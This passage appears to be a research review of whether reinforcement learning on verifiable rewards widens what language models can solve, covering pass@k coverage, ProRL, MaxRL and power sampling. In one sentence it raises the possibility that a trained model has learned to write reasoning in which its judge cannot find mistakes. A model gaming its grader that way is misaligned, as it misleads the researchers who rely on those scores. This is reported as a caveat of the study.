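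Cross-entropy depends on the average log ratio, while the coverage profile depends on how often the ratio is large. Suppose every solution in the data is correct and all others are wrong. Model A matches the data on 99% of problems but underestimates the probability of each correct solution by a factor of e^1000 on the other 1%. Model B underestimates it by a factor of e^5, or about 148, on every problem.

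| Model | Loss above the minimum | Coverage with 100 samples | Coverage with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 99% | 99% |
| B | 5 | 49% | 99.9% |

Model B has the lower loss, but A solves twice as many problems with 100 samples. With 1,000 samples, B solves slightly more. The loss alone doesn't show which model is the better starting point, because that depends on the sampling budget.

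A model's loss bounds its failure rate, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that Cov_N is at most the excess loss on whole solutions divided by log(N/e), so about e^(excess loss/ε) samples are enough to reduce the failure rate to ε. For model B and a failure rate of 10%, the bound gives e^50, or about 5 × 10^21 samples, although a few hundred are enough. The bound also gets looser for longer solutions, because the excess loss can grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

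Their main theorem shows that coverage can improve much faster than this suggests. To see why, suppose an event occurs in 0.1% of the data and a model learns from 500 examples. The event has a 61% chance of never appearing in those examples, in which case the best fit to them gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, even though it leaves only 0.1% of the data uncovered.

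The general proof uses the fact that the logarithmic loss punishes missing coverage. If a model makes a training example at least N times too unlikely, its log-likelihood on that example is at least log N lower than the true distribution's. A model that does this on a share s of n examples loses about s × n × log N. It can recover only a limited amount by fitting the other examples unusually well, so training for maximum likelihood won't choose it if s is large. The resulting bound on Cov_N has the form

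(fine complexity / log N + coarse complexity) / n

The two complexities measure how many meaningfully different models the training could have chosen, one at high precision and the other at low precision. Neither necessarily grows with solution length, and the bound improves as N increases, when the user can draw more samples.

Such a bound is useful only if the number of examples is large relative to the model's complexity. It is consistent with the experiment by Chen, Raventós and colleagues, in which repeated passes over 12,000 mathematics problems reduced coverage. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best fit. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can still get worse with length under plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch. This is because some problems produce much larger gradients than others, so no single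 step size suits them all. In their model, limiting the size of each update removes the dependence on length.

In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the loss kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. To choose a better checkpoint, the researchers compared the saved models in pairs. For each model, they counted the examples to which the other model gave at least N times as much probability. They chose the model whose highest count across its pairings was lowest, and it had higher pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

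Nobody can measure the coverage profile directly on ordinary training data, because it depends on the unknown true probability of each solution. *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@k with many samples as a substitute when judging a starting point for reinforcement learning. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N needs coverage, but say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear. Clay and colleagues present their *Forrest Gump* experiment as evidence for the coverage principle. The experiment supports the need for some starting probability when rewards are sparse, but doesn't test whether next-token training provides it.

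### Good coverage can disappear during training

Excellent coverage in the base model may not be enough, because reinforcement learning samples from the model as it changes. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a single problem on which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Best-of-N would find that answer within a few samples. REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient, first drives the answer's probability close to zero. It then needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε to come within ε of the maximum reward. This happens even with exact gradients, so unlucky sampling is not the cause.

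The reason is that common answers learn faster than rare ones. In this simple setting, each step changes an answer's score in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 20%, a second answer has reward 0.9 and probability 50%, and the remaining 30% is spread thinly over many answers with reward 0. The average reward is 0.65, so the best answer's score rises by 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 and the second answer's by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. After a small step, the average reward is higher but the best answer is slightly less likely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which this kind of loss is severe.

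Penalising distance from the base model doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is too weak to prevent the collapse. They instead penalise distance from a recent copy of the model and replace that copy regularly. The penalty can then be strong without holding the model near its starting point. Leaving out logarithms and constants, they prove that for models with fixed features, the number of steps grows only in proportion to 1/ε³ and to the average number of base-model samples needed to find a best answer.

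With a single problem and right-or-wrong rewards, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so this collapse can't occur while the average reward rises. It is more relevant when answers can earn partial credit. When many problems share the same weights, the average reward can rise even as the model loses its correct answers to some of them, as in the overtraining experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues.

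### Long solutions in real models

The most extreme results in these theorems apply when a model must find one exact text and is no better than chance at every token. A real solution can usually be worded in many acceptable ways, which makes success more likely. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that when only the final answer matters, coverage of answers is never worse than coverage of full solutions and can be better.

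They also note that most tokens are nearly certain once the earlier ones are known, and only a few involve a real choice. If a 1,000-token solution contains ten choices that the model gets right half the time and everything else is certain, its probability is 1 in 1,024. If the model gets each choice right only 10% of the time, the probability is 1 in 10 billion. The probability still falls exponentially, but it depends on the number of unlikely steps much more than on the number of tokens.

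Assuming fixed features is a more serious simplification. Reinforcement learning usually changes every layer of a network, so practice on one problem can change how the model represents another. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning behaves almost as if the features were fixed, but they say that extending their algorithms to general models is perhaps the most important open question. The lower bounds can also rely on problems that have little in common, while real training sets contain many related ones. Zhu and Han's model improved on hard problems outside its training set by practicing on related ones.

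## Does reinforcement learning solve problems the base model cannot?

The lower bounds describe worst cases, so they don't show how often real training enables a model to solve problems its base model could not. To measure this, researchers compare hundreds or thousands of samples per problem from a model before and after RLVR. Most of these studies find that the trained model solves fewer problems than its base model when both get enough attempts. Several find the opposite, and part of the disagreement is over what counts as solving a problem.

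### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared published RLVR models with the models they were trained from. For mathematics, the starting models were mainly pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that used GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only correct answers. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without solved examples. The lack of examples put the pretrained models at a disadvantage, because they often wrote badly formatted or meaningless answers.

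The trained models were more accurate with one sample, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model's coverage was about 9 points higher than the trained model's at 128 samples. Two other trained models, chosen for their high scores on AIME 2024, led their base models on that benchmark by nearly 30 points with one sample but fell behind as the number of samples grew. Trained models also lost their lead on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images, where training had started from fine-tuned models.

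Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same set and on MATH-500.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
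| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the Omni-MATH test problems, accuracy nearly tripled, while coverage fell by about 5 percentage points (43 problems), mostly after step 150. On MATH-500, coverage rose by five problems and then fell below its starting value.

The same experiment compared GRPO with five other algorithms. All six trained models had slightly higher coverage than the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three did on the Omni-MATH test, by at most 0.6 points. Leads this small could be due to chance, but they don't fit the paper's summary that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones as k increases.

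Less varied sampling explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Drawing 32 samples per problem during training instead of 8 also improved coverage a little, but not to the base model's level.

### Problems gained and problems lost

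A coverage curve shows only the net change in the number of problems a model can solve. If a model can no longer solve ten problems after training but can solve five new ones, coverage falls by five, and the curve doesn't show the gains. The strong claim, that training never enables a model to solve problems its base model cannot, therefore has to be tested problem by problem.

Yue and colleagues compared, on a small scale, which problems models solved before and after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a trained model failed on four problems that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not.

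Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to thousands of problems and sorted them into four categories. A problem is preserved if both models solve it at least once, lost if only the base model does, gained if only the trained model does, and never solved if neither does.

| Trained model | Preserved | Lost | Gained | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 | 805 |
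| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (mathematics with images) | 781 | 4 | 3 | 516 |

The first six models got 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and between 1,024 and 16,384 on other tasks. OLMo-2-1B got 256.

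Losses outnumber gains in every row. Chance in sampling also moves problems between categories, but it should produce about as many gains as losses. Splits of 163 losses to 36 gains and 56 to 28 are far too uneven to be due to chance. The splits for Phi-4, OLMo and the image model could be, so the data on those three are compatible with no net change.

The base models also already solved most of the problems, which left few new ones for reinforcement learning to solve. ProRL's base model solved 2,563 of the 3,404 problems. The first version of ProRL failed on 6% of those and solved 4% of the other 841, so the rates of loss and gain are much closer than the raw counts.

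ProRL is the best-known case for the view that reinforcement learning can solve problems the base model cannot. Liu and colleagues developed it in 2025 to run reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and periodically reset the reference model used to limit drift. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) cites ProRL as evidence that training on a mixture of reasoning puzzles can improve pass@k on a type of puzzle left out of training.

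The retest by Wu and colleagues included puzzles that ProRL's developers had singled out as hard for the base model. The results differed by puzzle:

- On a hard graph-colouring task, accuracy with one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.
- On three other tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL was still ahead at the largest budget tested.
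- On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

The second group is evidence against the strong claim, at least for budgets of that size, but it is a small part of what the model learned from ProRL training.

ProRL was meant to preserve exploration, and the model's average uncertainty about the next token did rise during training. But its final answers became more concentrated, with their entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66 on the mathematics benchmarks. Both can happen at once because a model can vary its wording more while trying fewer different answers.

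### How likely the solutions were before training

Yue and colleagues make a further claim, that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. Their evidence is perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = e^(−(1/T) × log P(text))

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and 2 means it was on average as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. For two AIME 2024 problems, one study measured the base model's perplexity on 16 of its own solutions and 16 from the trained model. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more likely solutions.

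This shows that the trained model's solutions have ordinary perplexity under the base model, but perplexity is an average over tokens, so one decisive, unlikely step may barely change it. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the rest are nearly certain. That token makes the solution 10,000 times less likely but raises the perplexity by only 0.9%. The two problems were also chosen at random, so training may not have made a difference on them.

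Wu and colleagues took solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how likely ProRL and its base model were to write them. On the OlympiadBench problems that ProRL solved but its base model did not, the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions fell from 1.41 to 1.28. For a 1,000-token solution, that drop makes the text about 10^42 times more likely. On problems that only the base model solved, or that neither solved, the stronger models' solutions became less likely. Training therefore does much more than rescale a few probabilities, making some good solutions far more likely and others less likely.

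### Imitation from the same starting point

Distillation gives the model solutions that it didn't have to find itself. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had higher coverage than the base model at every k. Comparing this distilled model with the reinforcement-learning model doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the two learned from different problems.

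Wu and colleagues kept more of the conditions equal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepMath-103K problem set by supervised fine-tuning and, separately, by reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives coverage at 256 samples, and its last two columns show the numbers of problems gained and lost.

| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuned | DAPO | Fine-tuned: gained, lost | DAPO: gained, lost |
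|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 15, 2 | 6, 12 |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% | 28, 18 | 12, 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% | 49, 25 | 25, 61 |

The DAPO model often did better than the fine-tuned model with few samples. On Minerva, it solved 40.8% of problems in one attempt, while the fine-tuned model solved 36.0%. But fine-tuning raised coverage on all four benchmarks, so neither the model's size nor the choice of problems prevented broader coverage. Reinforcement learning gained 45 problems on these benchmarks but lost 107.

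### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All the mathematics results so far are based only on whether the final answer is correct, so lucky guesses can inflate coverage at large k. Wu and colleagues drew 8,192 samples per problem on AIME 2024 and found coverage of 83.3% for ProRL and 93.3% for its base model, a difference of three problems. A model's coverage would also fall in this way if it stopped guessing but lost no ability.

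*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts a sample only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. It can give a much lower score. If a base model guesses the right answer in 0.5% of attempts and reaches it through correct reasoning in 0.01%, then 1,024 attempts have a 99% chance of including the right answer but only a 10% chance of including a sound solution.

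Wen and colleagues compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO on 17,000 mathematics problems. They had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model check each solution several times, and they report results under three rules, counting the reasoning as correct if any, most or all of the checks pass.

With ordinary pass@k, the base and trained models' scores crossed, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the solutions. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 because the base model could already solve most of those problems with sound reasoning. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form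 answers, whereas the training problems all had whole-number answers.

They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share c of the samples reason soundly, the average GRPO advantage in a large group is

(1 − c)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and −c(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning

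where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For example, let c be 10%, α 90% and β 5%. A third of the right answers are then lucky, and each lucky sample gets as much credit as a sound one. But most unsound samples fail, so on average sound reasoning has an advantage of +2.24 and unsound reasoning −0.25. Training makes sound reasoning more common.

The argument holds only if c is above zero, because if no sample contains sound reasoning, training can reinforce only the guesses. The theorem therefore explains how sound reasoning becomes more frequent, which is compatible with sharpening. The case for expansion depends on the AIME measurements.

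Those measurements depend on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues read cases where the judge had rejected the reasoning behind every right answer to a problem, and agreed with its verdicts. This check can't detect the opposite error, where the judge accepts flawed reasoning. They acknowledge that their results could also mean the trained model has learned to write reasoning in which this judge can't find mistakes. Even on training problems that the model had learned to answer almost perfectly, the judge typically still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the model's right answers.

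Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand for the GSM8K problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the base model had sound solutions to five of the six it answered, and the trained model to four of six. These samples are tiny and come from smaller models, but they suggest that trained models make lucky guesses too.

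Lucky guesses are rare in programming, and the curves in Yue and colleagues crossed there too, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. But Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was trained from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead of that starting model with up to 1,024 samples on most of the six versions of LiveCodeBench they tested. Skywork-OR1, trained from the same starting model, also stayed ahead on the one version they tested, though at large K its lead came only from the medium and hard problems.

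Wu and colleagues also tested AceReason and Skywork models of this size. Outside mathematics, each lost about twice as many problems as it gained. AceReason lost 47 and gained 23, while Skywork lost 52 and gained 24. These counts combine LiveCodeBench with factual, scientific and logic questions, so they may hide a gain in programming. The programming evidence remains mixed, and here the cause must lie in the models and how developers trained them.

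### Giving rare successes more weight

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate p. Raising p from 90% to 95% on one problem is then worth as much as raising it from zero to 5% on another. Tajwar and colleagues argue that this choice of objective causes much of the lost coverage. Their method, MaxRL, aims to maximise the average of log p instead, which is the standard objective in supervised learning. They use the expansion

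log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The kth term in the series for −log p is the chance that k samples all fail, divided by k. Maximising log p therefore improves pass@k for every k, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. A limited number of samples can estimate only part of the series, but more samples cover more terms.

MaxRL changes one line of the GRPO program, dividing each advantage by the mean of the group's rewards instead of their standard deviation. The table shows the effect for a group of 16 samples.

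| Correct samples | GRPO, each correct | MaxRL, each correct | GRPO, each wrong | MaxRL, each wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 15 | −0.26 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 3 | −0.58 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.07 | −3.87 | −1 |

Compared with GRPO, this method gives about four times as much weight to a single success in 16 samples, and about a quarter as much to a problem the model has nearly mastered. If all 16 samples fail, the model learns nothing from the problem under either method.

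Tajwar and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with MaxRL and with GRPO, using about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. They tested the models on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. MaxRL raised pass@k above the base model's in seven of the eight pairings of model and benchmark, while GRPO lost coverage at large k. MaxRL's single-sample accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's. Both methods used the same models, problems and number of samples, so the difference comes from the objective.

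These benchmarks check only final answers, and MaxRL kept the models' outputs more varied than GRPO did, so some of the extra coverage may come from guessing a wider range of answers. Majority voting is a partial check, because scattered guesses rarely win a vote. On BeyondAIME, majority voting gave the correct answer on 7% of problems for both the 4-billion-parameter base model and its GRPO version, and on 14% for the MaxRL version. That is a real improvement, but making the base model's existing correct solutions more likely would also raise voting accuracy.

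Guessing is less of a concern in a maze task, where the model must write a complete route to the goal. Tajwar and colleagues trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, on 17-by-17 mazes. After 20,000 training steps with GRPO, the model solved 39.6% of new mazes in one attempt and 43.0% within 256 attempts, so retries had almost stopped helping. With MaxRL, it solved 84.4% in one attempt and 94.3% within 256.

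The advantage can shrink when training repeats the same problems. In a third experiment, a model with 360 million parameters went through the GSM8K training problems 50 times. MaxRL was the only method compared that kept coverage above the base model's for much of the run, though not all of it. It still ended with 83.4% coverage at 1,024 samples, compared with 48.8% for GRPO.

### An early rise and a later plateau

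The findings can be reconciled if training first widens coverage and then only makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *Ring-Zero*, where they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest model in the other studies. During early training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The researchers call the two phases discovery and sharpening.

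Yue and colleagues found that coverage on MATH-500 had risen by step 150 and fell afterwards, which fits this account. Their Omni-MATH results don't fit, because coverage was lower at every later checkpoint. Wu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model about every 30 steps during DAPO training. Its coverage at 256 samples on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps and never exceeded its starting value. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage rose before it fell, but each peak was only one problem above the starting value.

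That model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which may be why there were so few new solutions left to find. Tang and colleagues note that their model, which was purely pretrained, rarely wrote out its reasoning before reinforcement learning. They also raised the maximum solution length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during training. Learning to write longer solutions and finish them properly could help the model solve more problems in 1,024 attempts, even if it found no new mathematical ideas. This would still count as expansion under the definition of effective support, though of a less interesting kind.

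The plateau also has more than one possible explanation. Tang and colleagues conclude that pretrained knowledge forms "a rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can reach. The plateau could also come from the algorithm or training problems used in that run, or from the fixed benchmark, where coverage levels off once few solvable problems remain. In the MaxRL experiments, a different objective raised coverage from the same starting model, so a limit reached by one method need not be the model's limit.

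### When coverage grows

The evidence is strongest for the objective, because Tajwar and colleagues changed it while holding the model and data fixed. Their language models had at most 4 billion parameters, so how much the change would help a large model is still uncertain.

A weak base model leaves more room for improvement. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-2-1B solved 12% of the problems its base model had failed, compared with at most 6% for the other models that Wu and colleagues tested. But OLMo's base model had only 256 attempts at each problem, while most of the others had thousands, so it would probably have solved some of those problems with a few hundred more attempts.

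Reinforcement learning may solve problems the base model cannot when the tasks are unfamiliar, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first seems. Of the 48 problems that the second version of ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics, but so were far more of the unsolved problems. ProRL gained 5.5% of those and 6.6% of the unsolved mathematics problems, so the totals show no advantage for unfamiliar subjects. The particular puzzles on which ProRL stayed ahead at every budget are better evidence. Tajwar and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Cheng and colleagues, which found that pass@k improved most on tasks that were less likely to appear in pretraining.

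According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL paper suggested that earlier studies had trained on a single subject and stopped before the model could explore. More steps alone don't seem to be enough. When Yue and colleagues extended their GRPO run from 150 to 450 steps on the same 2,000 problems, accuracy on the Omni-MATH test rose another 3 points, but coverage fell another 4.

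## What the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning consists of

Reinforcement learning sometimes raises coverage and sometimes lowers it, but it usually raises pass@1. The gain in pass@1 can come from finishing more solutions before the model runs out of tokens, making fewer mistakes on problems it could already solve, solving problems it couldn't solve before, or a mix of these. Two studies from October 2026 tried to separate these changes, one by splitting the gain into parts and the other by transferring pieces of a trained model's behaviour to its base model to see how much of the gain came with them.

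### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from. They have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and several also appear in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem within a fixed token budget. A solution that hits the budget before giving an answer scores zero, so

pass@1 = share of samples that finish × accuracy of the finished samples

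A change in pass@1 then has two parts:

finishing = change in the share that finish × trained model's accuracy once finished

reliability = starting model's share that finish × change in accuracy once finished

Suppose the starting model finishes 50% of its samples and gets 60% of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 70% of those right. Accuracy rises from 30% to 63%. Finishing more samples accounts for 28 points of the gain (0.4 × 0.7), and getting a larger share of finished samples right accounts for the other 5 (0.5 × 0.1).

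The third part, reach, covers problems that one model solves and the other leaves unsolved. A model leaves a problem unsolved if it finishes all eight samples and gets every one wrong. Yang calculates reach by adding up the trained model's accuracy on each problem the starting model left unsolved, subtracting the starting model's accuracy on each problem the trained model left unsolved, and dividing the result by the total number of problems. Yang adjusts the other two parts so that all three add up exactly to the change in pass@1.

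The part that contributes most to the gain depends on whether the starting model had enough tokens. The table gives the average gain in percentage points on 300 physics problems, at each model's training token limit.

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose starting models often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| The other sixteen | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All twenty | +1.7 | +2.6 |

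Average reach over the twenty was 0.3 points.

The second version of ProRL is the clearest case of a gain from finishing more solutions. Within its limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model finished 45% of its solutions and the trained model finished 99%. Finishing more solutions added 20.3 points to accuracy, while reliability fell by 2.6. That fall is misleading because the newly finished problems were harder than the rest, and on problems that both models finished, reliability rose by 2.3 points.

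A larger token budget often gives the starting model the same benefit. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models with 4,000 tokens. On fresh samples at that limit, the trained models got 68% right and the starting models got 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models got 80% right. A comparison at a tight budget can therefore make a model seem better at reasoning when it only writes shorter solutions. It can also make a model seem worse at reasoning than it is, since some models learn to write longer solutions under a generous limit and then score badly under a short one.

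Reliability is the more consistent gain. It rose on physics for all sixteen models whose starting models had enough tokens. Yet wherever the developers stated the training mix, physics made up at most about 1% of the data, except in ProRL. Some of this gain is in how the models write their answers. In 12 of 40 randomly sampled problems on which a trained model was right more often, the two solutions compared differed only in answer form or grading.

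### How to read the figure for reach

The highest reach for any model was 2.1 points on 276 recent competition problems, 1.8 on 671 harder physics problems, 1.3 on the main physics set and 0.5 on MATH-500. These numbers are small, but using eight samples affects how to interpret them.

A problem counts as unsolved by the starting model only if all eight samples finished and none was correct. Problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes failed to finish accounted for about a tenth of the total gain when the token limit was high and about a third when it was low. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models got right. Counting this group as unsolved would raise ProRL's reach from zero to 6.7 points, but no other model's reach would rise above 2 points.

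The definition is also noisy, because eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. If both models solve a problem on 10% of attempts, the starting model will fail all eight 43% of the time, and any success by the trained model will then look like a gain. Subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved cancels this error on average, but it also cancels real gains against real losses, as a coverage curve does.

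Yang therefore checked individual problems as well. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, there were 392 cases in which only the trained model solved a physics problem and 457 in which only the starting model did. In about two thirds of each group, the losing model had left at least one sample unfinished. From the rest, Yang took 121 of the trained models' wins and drew 56 more samples from the starting model on each:

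- The starting model solved 87 of the 121.
- Another 22 were no longer wins for the trained model alone when both models were sampled again.
- In nine, the starting model's answer was wrong only in form.
- Three held up as real differences in physics.

Reading another 23 cases, without the extra samples, found two more that held up. In total, 5 of the 144 apparent discoveries held up (3.5%), and two of them were ProRL's. The starting model could solve most of the 144 problems within 64 attempts.

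The choice of models also limits how far this result extends. Thirteen of the 20 started from models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the other seven from models that already wrote long reasoning, so there may have been few new solutions left to find. It is also unclear what happens in larger models. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had higher reach on the main physics set than any smaller one, but a more lenient check of answers cut the largest model's reach from 1.3 points to 0.4.

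### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a purely pretrained model, with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The next experiment ran the base model and the trained model together. At every step, both models ranked the possible next tokens for the same text. If their top choices differed, the program used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and this recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy (95% interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

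The first borrowed word was always "Alright", which is how the trained model usually begins. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of that word alone.

| Method | pass@1 | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's top choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
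| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

One word accounts for a third of the gain, which is surprisingly large. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have had a better way of working on these problems but rarely began that way. More than half of the gain came from later choices, though, and the third row shows that most of their benefit depended on their being the trained model's choices, not just on taking a top choice instead of sampling.

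These choices are hard to imitate with a rule. The trained model writes "Wait", which signals a pause for checking, about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at places where the trained model often does, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In the successful solutions they examined, three quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were words that open a solution or signal a pause.

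The combined solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so even at four per cent, the trained model chose about 250 tokens per solution on average. Those choices also changed what the base model generated afterwards. Without them, the base model's solutions averaged only about 3,200 tokens.

### More coverage than either model

With many samples, the combination solved more problems than the trained model did:

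| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model had disappeared by 256 samples, as in many of the earlier pass@k comparisons. The combination of the two models was 6.1 points ahead of the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). The combination's lead over the base model was almost as large, but its 95% interval just included zero. Generating 92% of the solutions entirely with the trained model and the rest entirely with the base model gave only 61.5%, so the advantage came from combining the models within a solution.

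Lucky guesses don't explain well why the combination beat the base model, because the combination gave fewer different answers per problem. It did give more different answers than the trained model, so guessing could explain part of its lead over that model.

The trained model's better decisions at certain points can therefore be separated, at least partly, from its loss of variety, which shows in how it starts nearly every solution the same way. Among 16 solutions to a problem, it produced 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 9.7 for the combination and 15.6 for the base model. The combination is more a diagnostic tool than a practical method, because both models have to run for every token.

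### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, making its favoured solutions more likely, then sharpening it directly should give the same gain without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a way to do this called power sampling. It aims to draw each solution x with probability

p(x)^α / Z

where p(x) is its probability under the base model, α is greater than 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one solution is twice as likely as another, α = 4 makes it 16 times as likely.

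Power sampling differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a solution can start with token A, which leads to one continuation with a probability of 40%, or with token B, which leads to three continuations with 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling weights A by 0.4² = 0.16 and B by 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it chooses A 57% of the time. The equivalent low temperature also weights A by 0.16 but weights B by 0.6² = 0.36, so it chooses A only 31% of the time. Power sampling favours a token that leads to one likely solution over a token that leads to several less likely ones.

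Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities:

1. Write the next block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, R), where R = [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)]. Here q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version.
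4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

With enough repetitions, the accepted texts follow the target distribution. On MATH-500, the method used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives accuracy for one returned answer. The GRPO models had trained only on MATH problems.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
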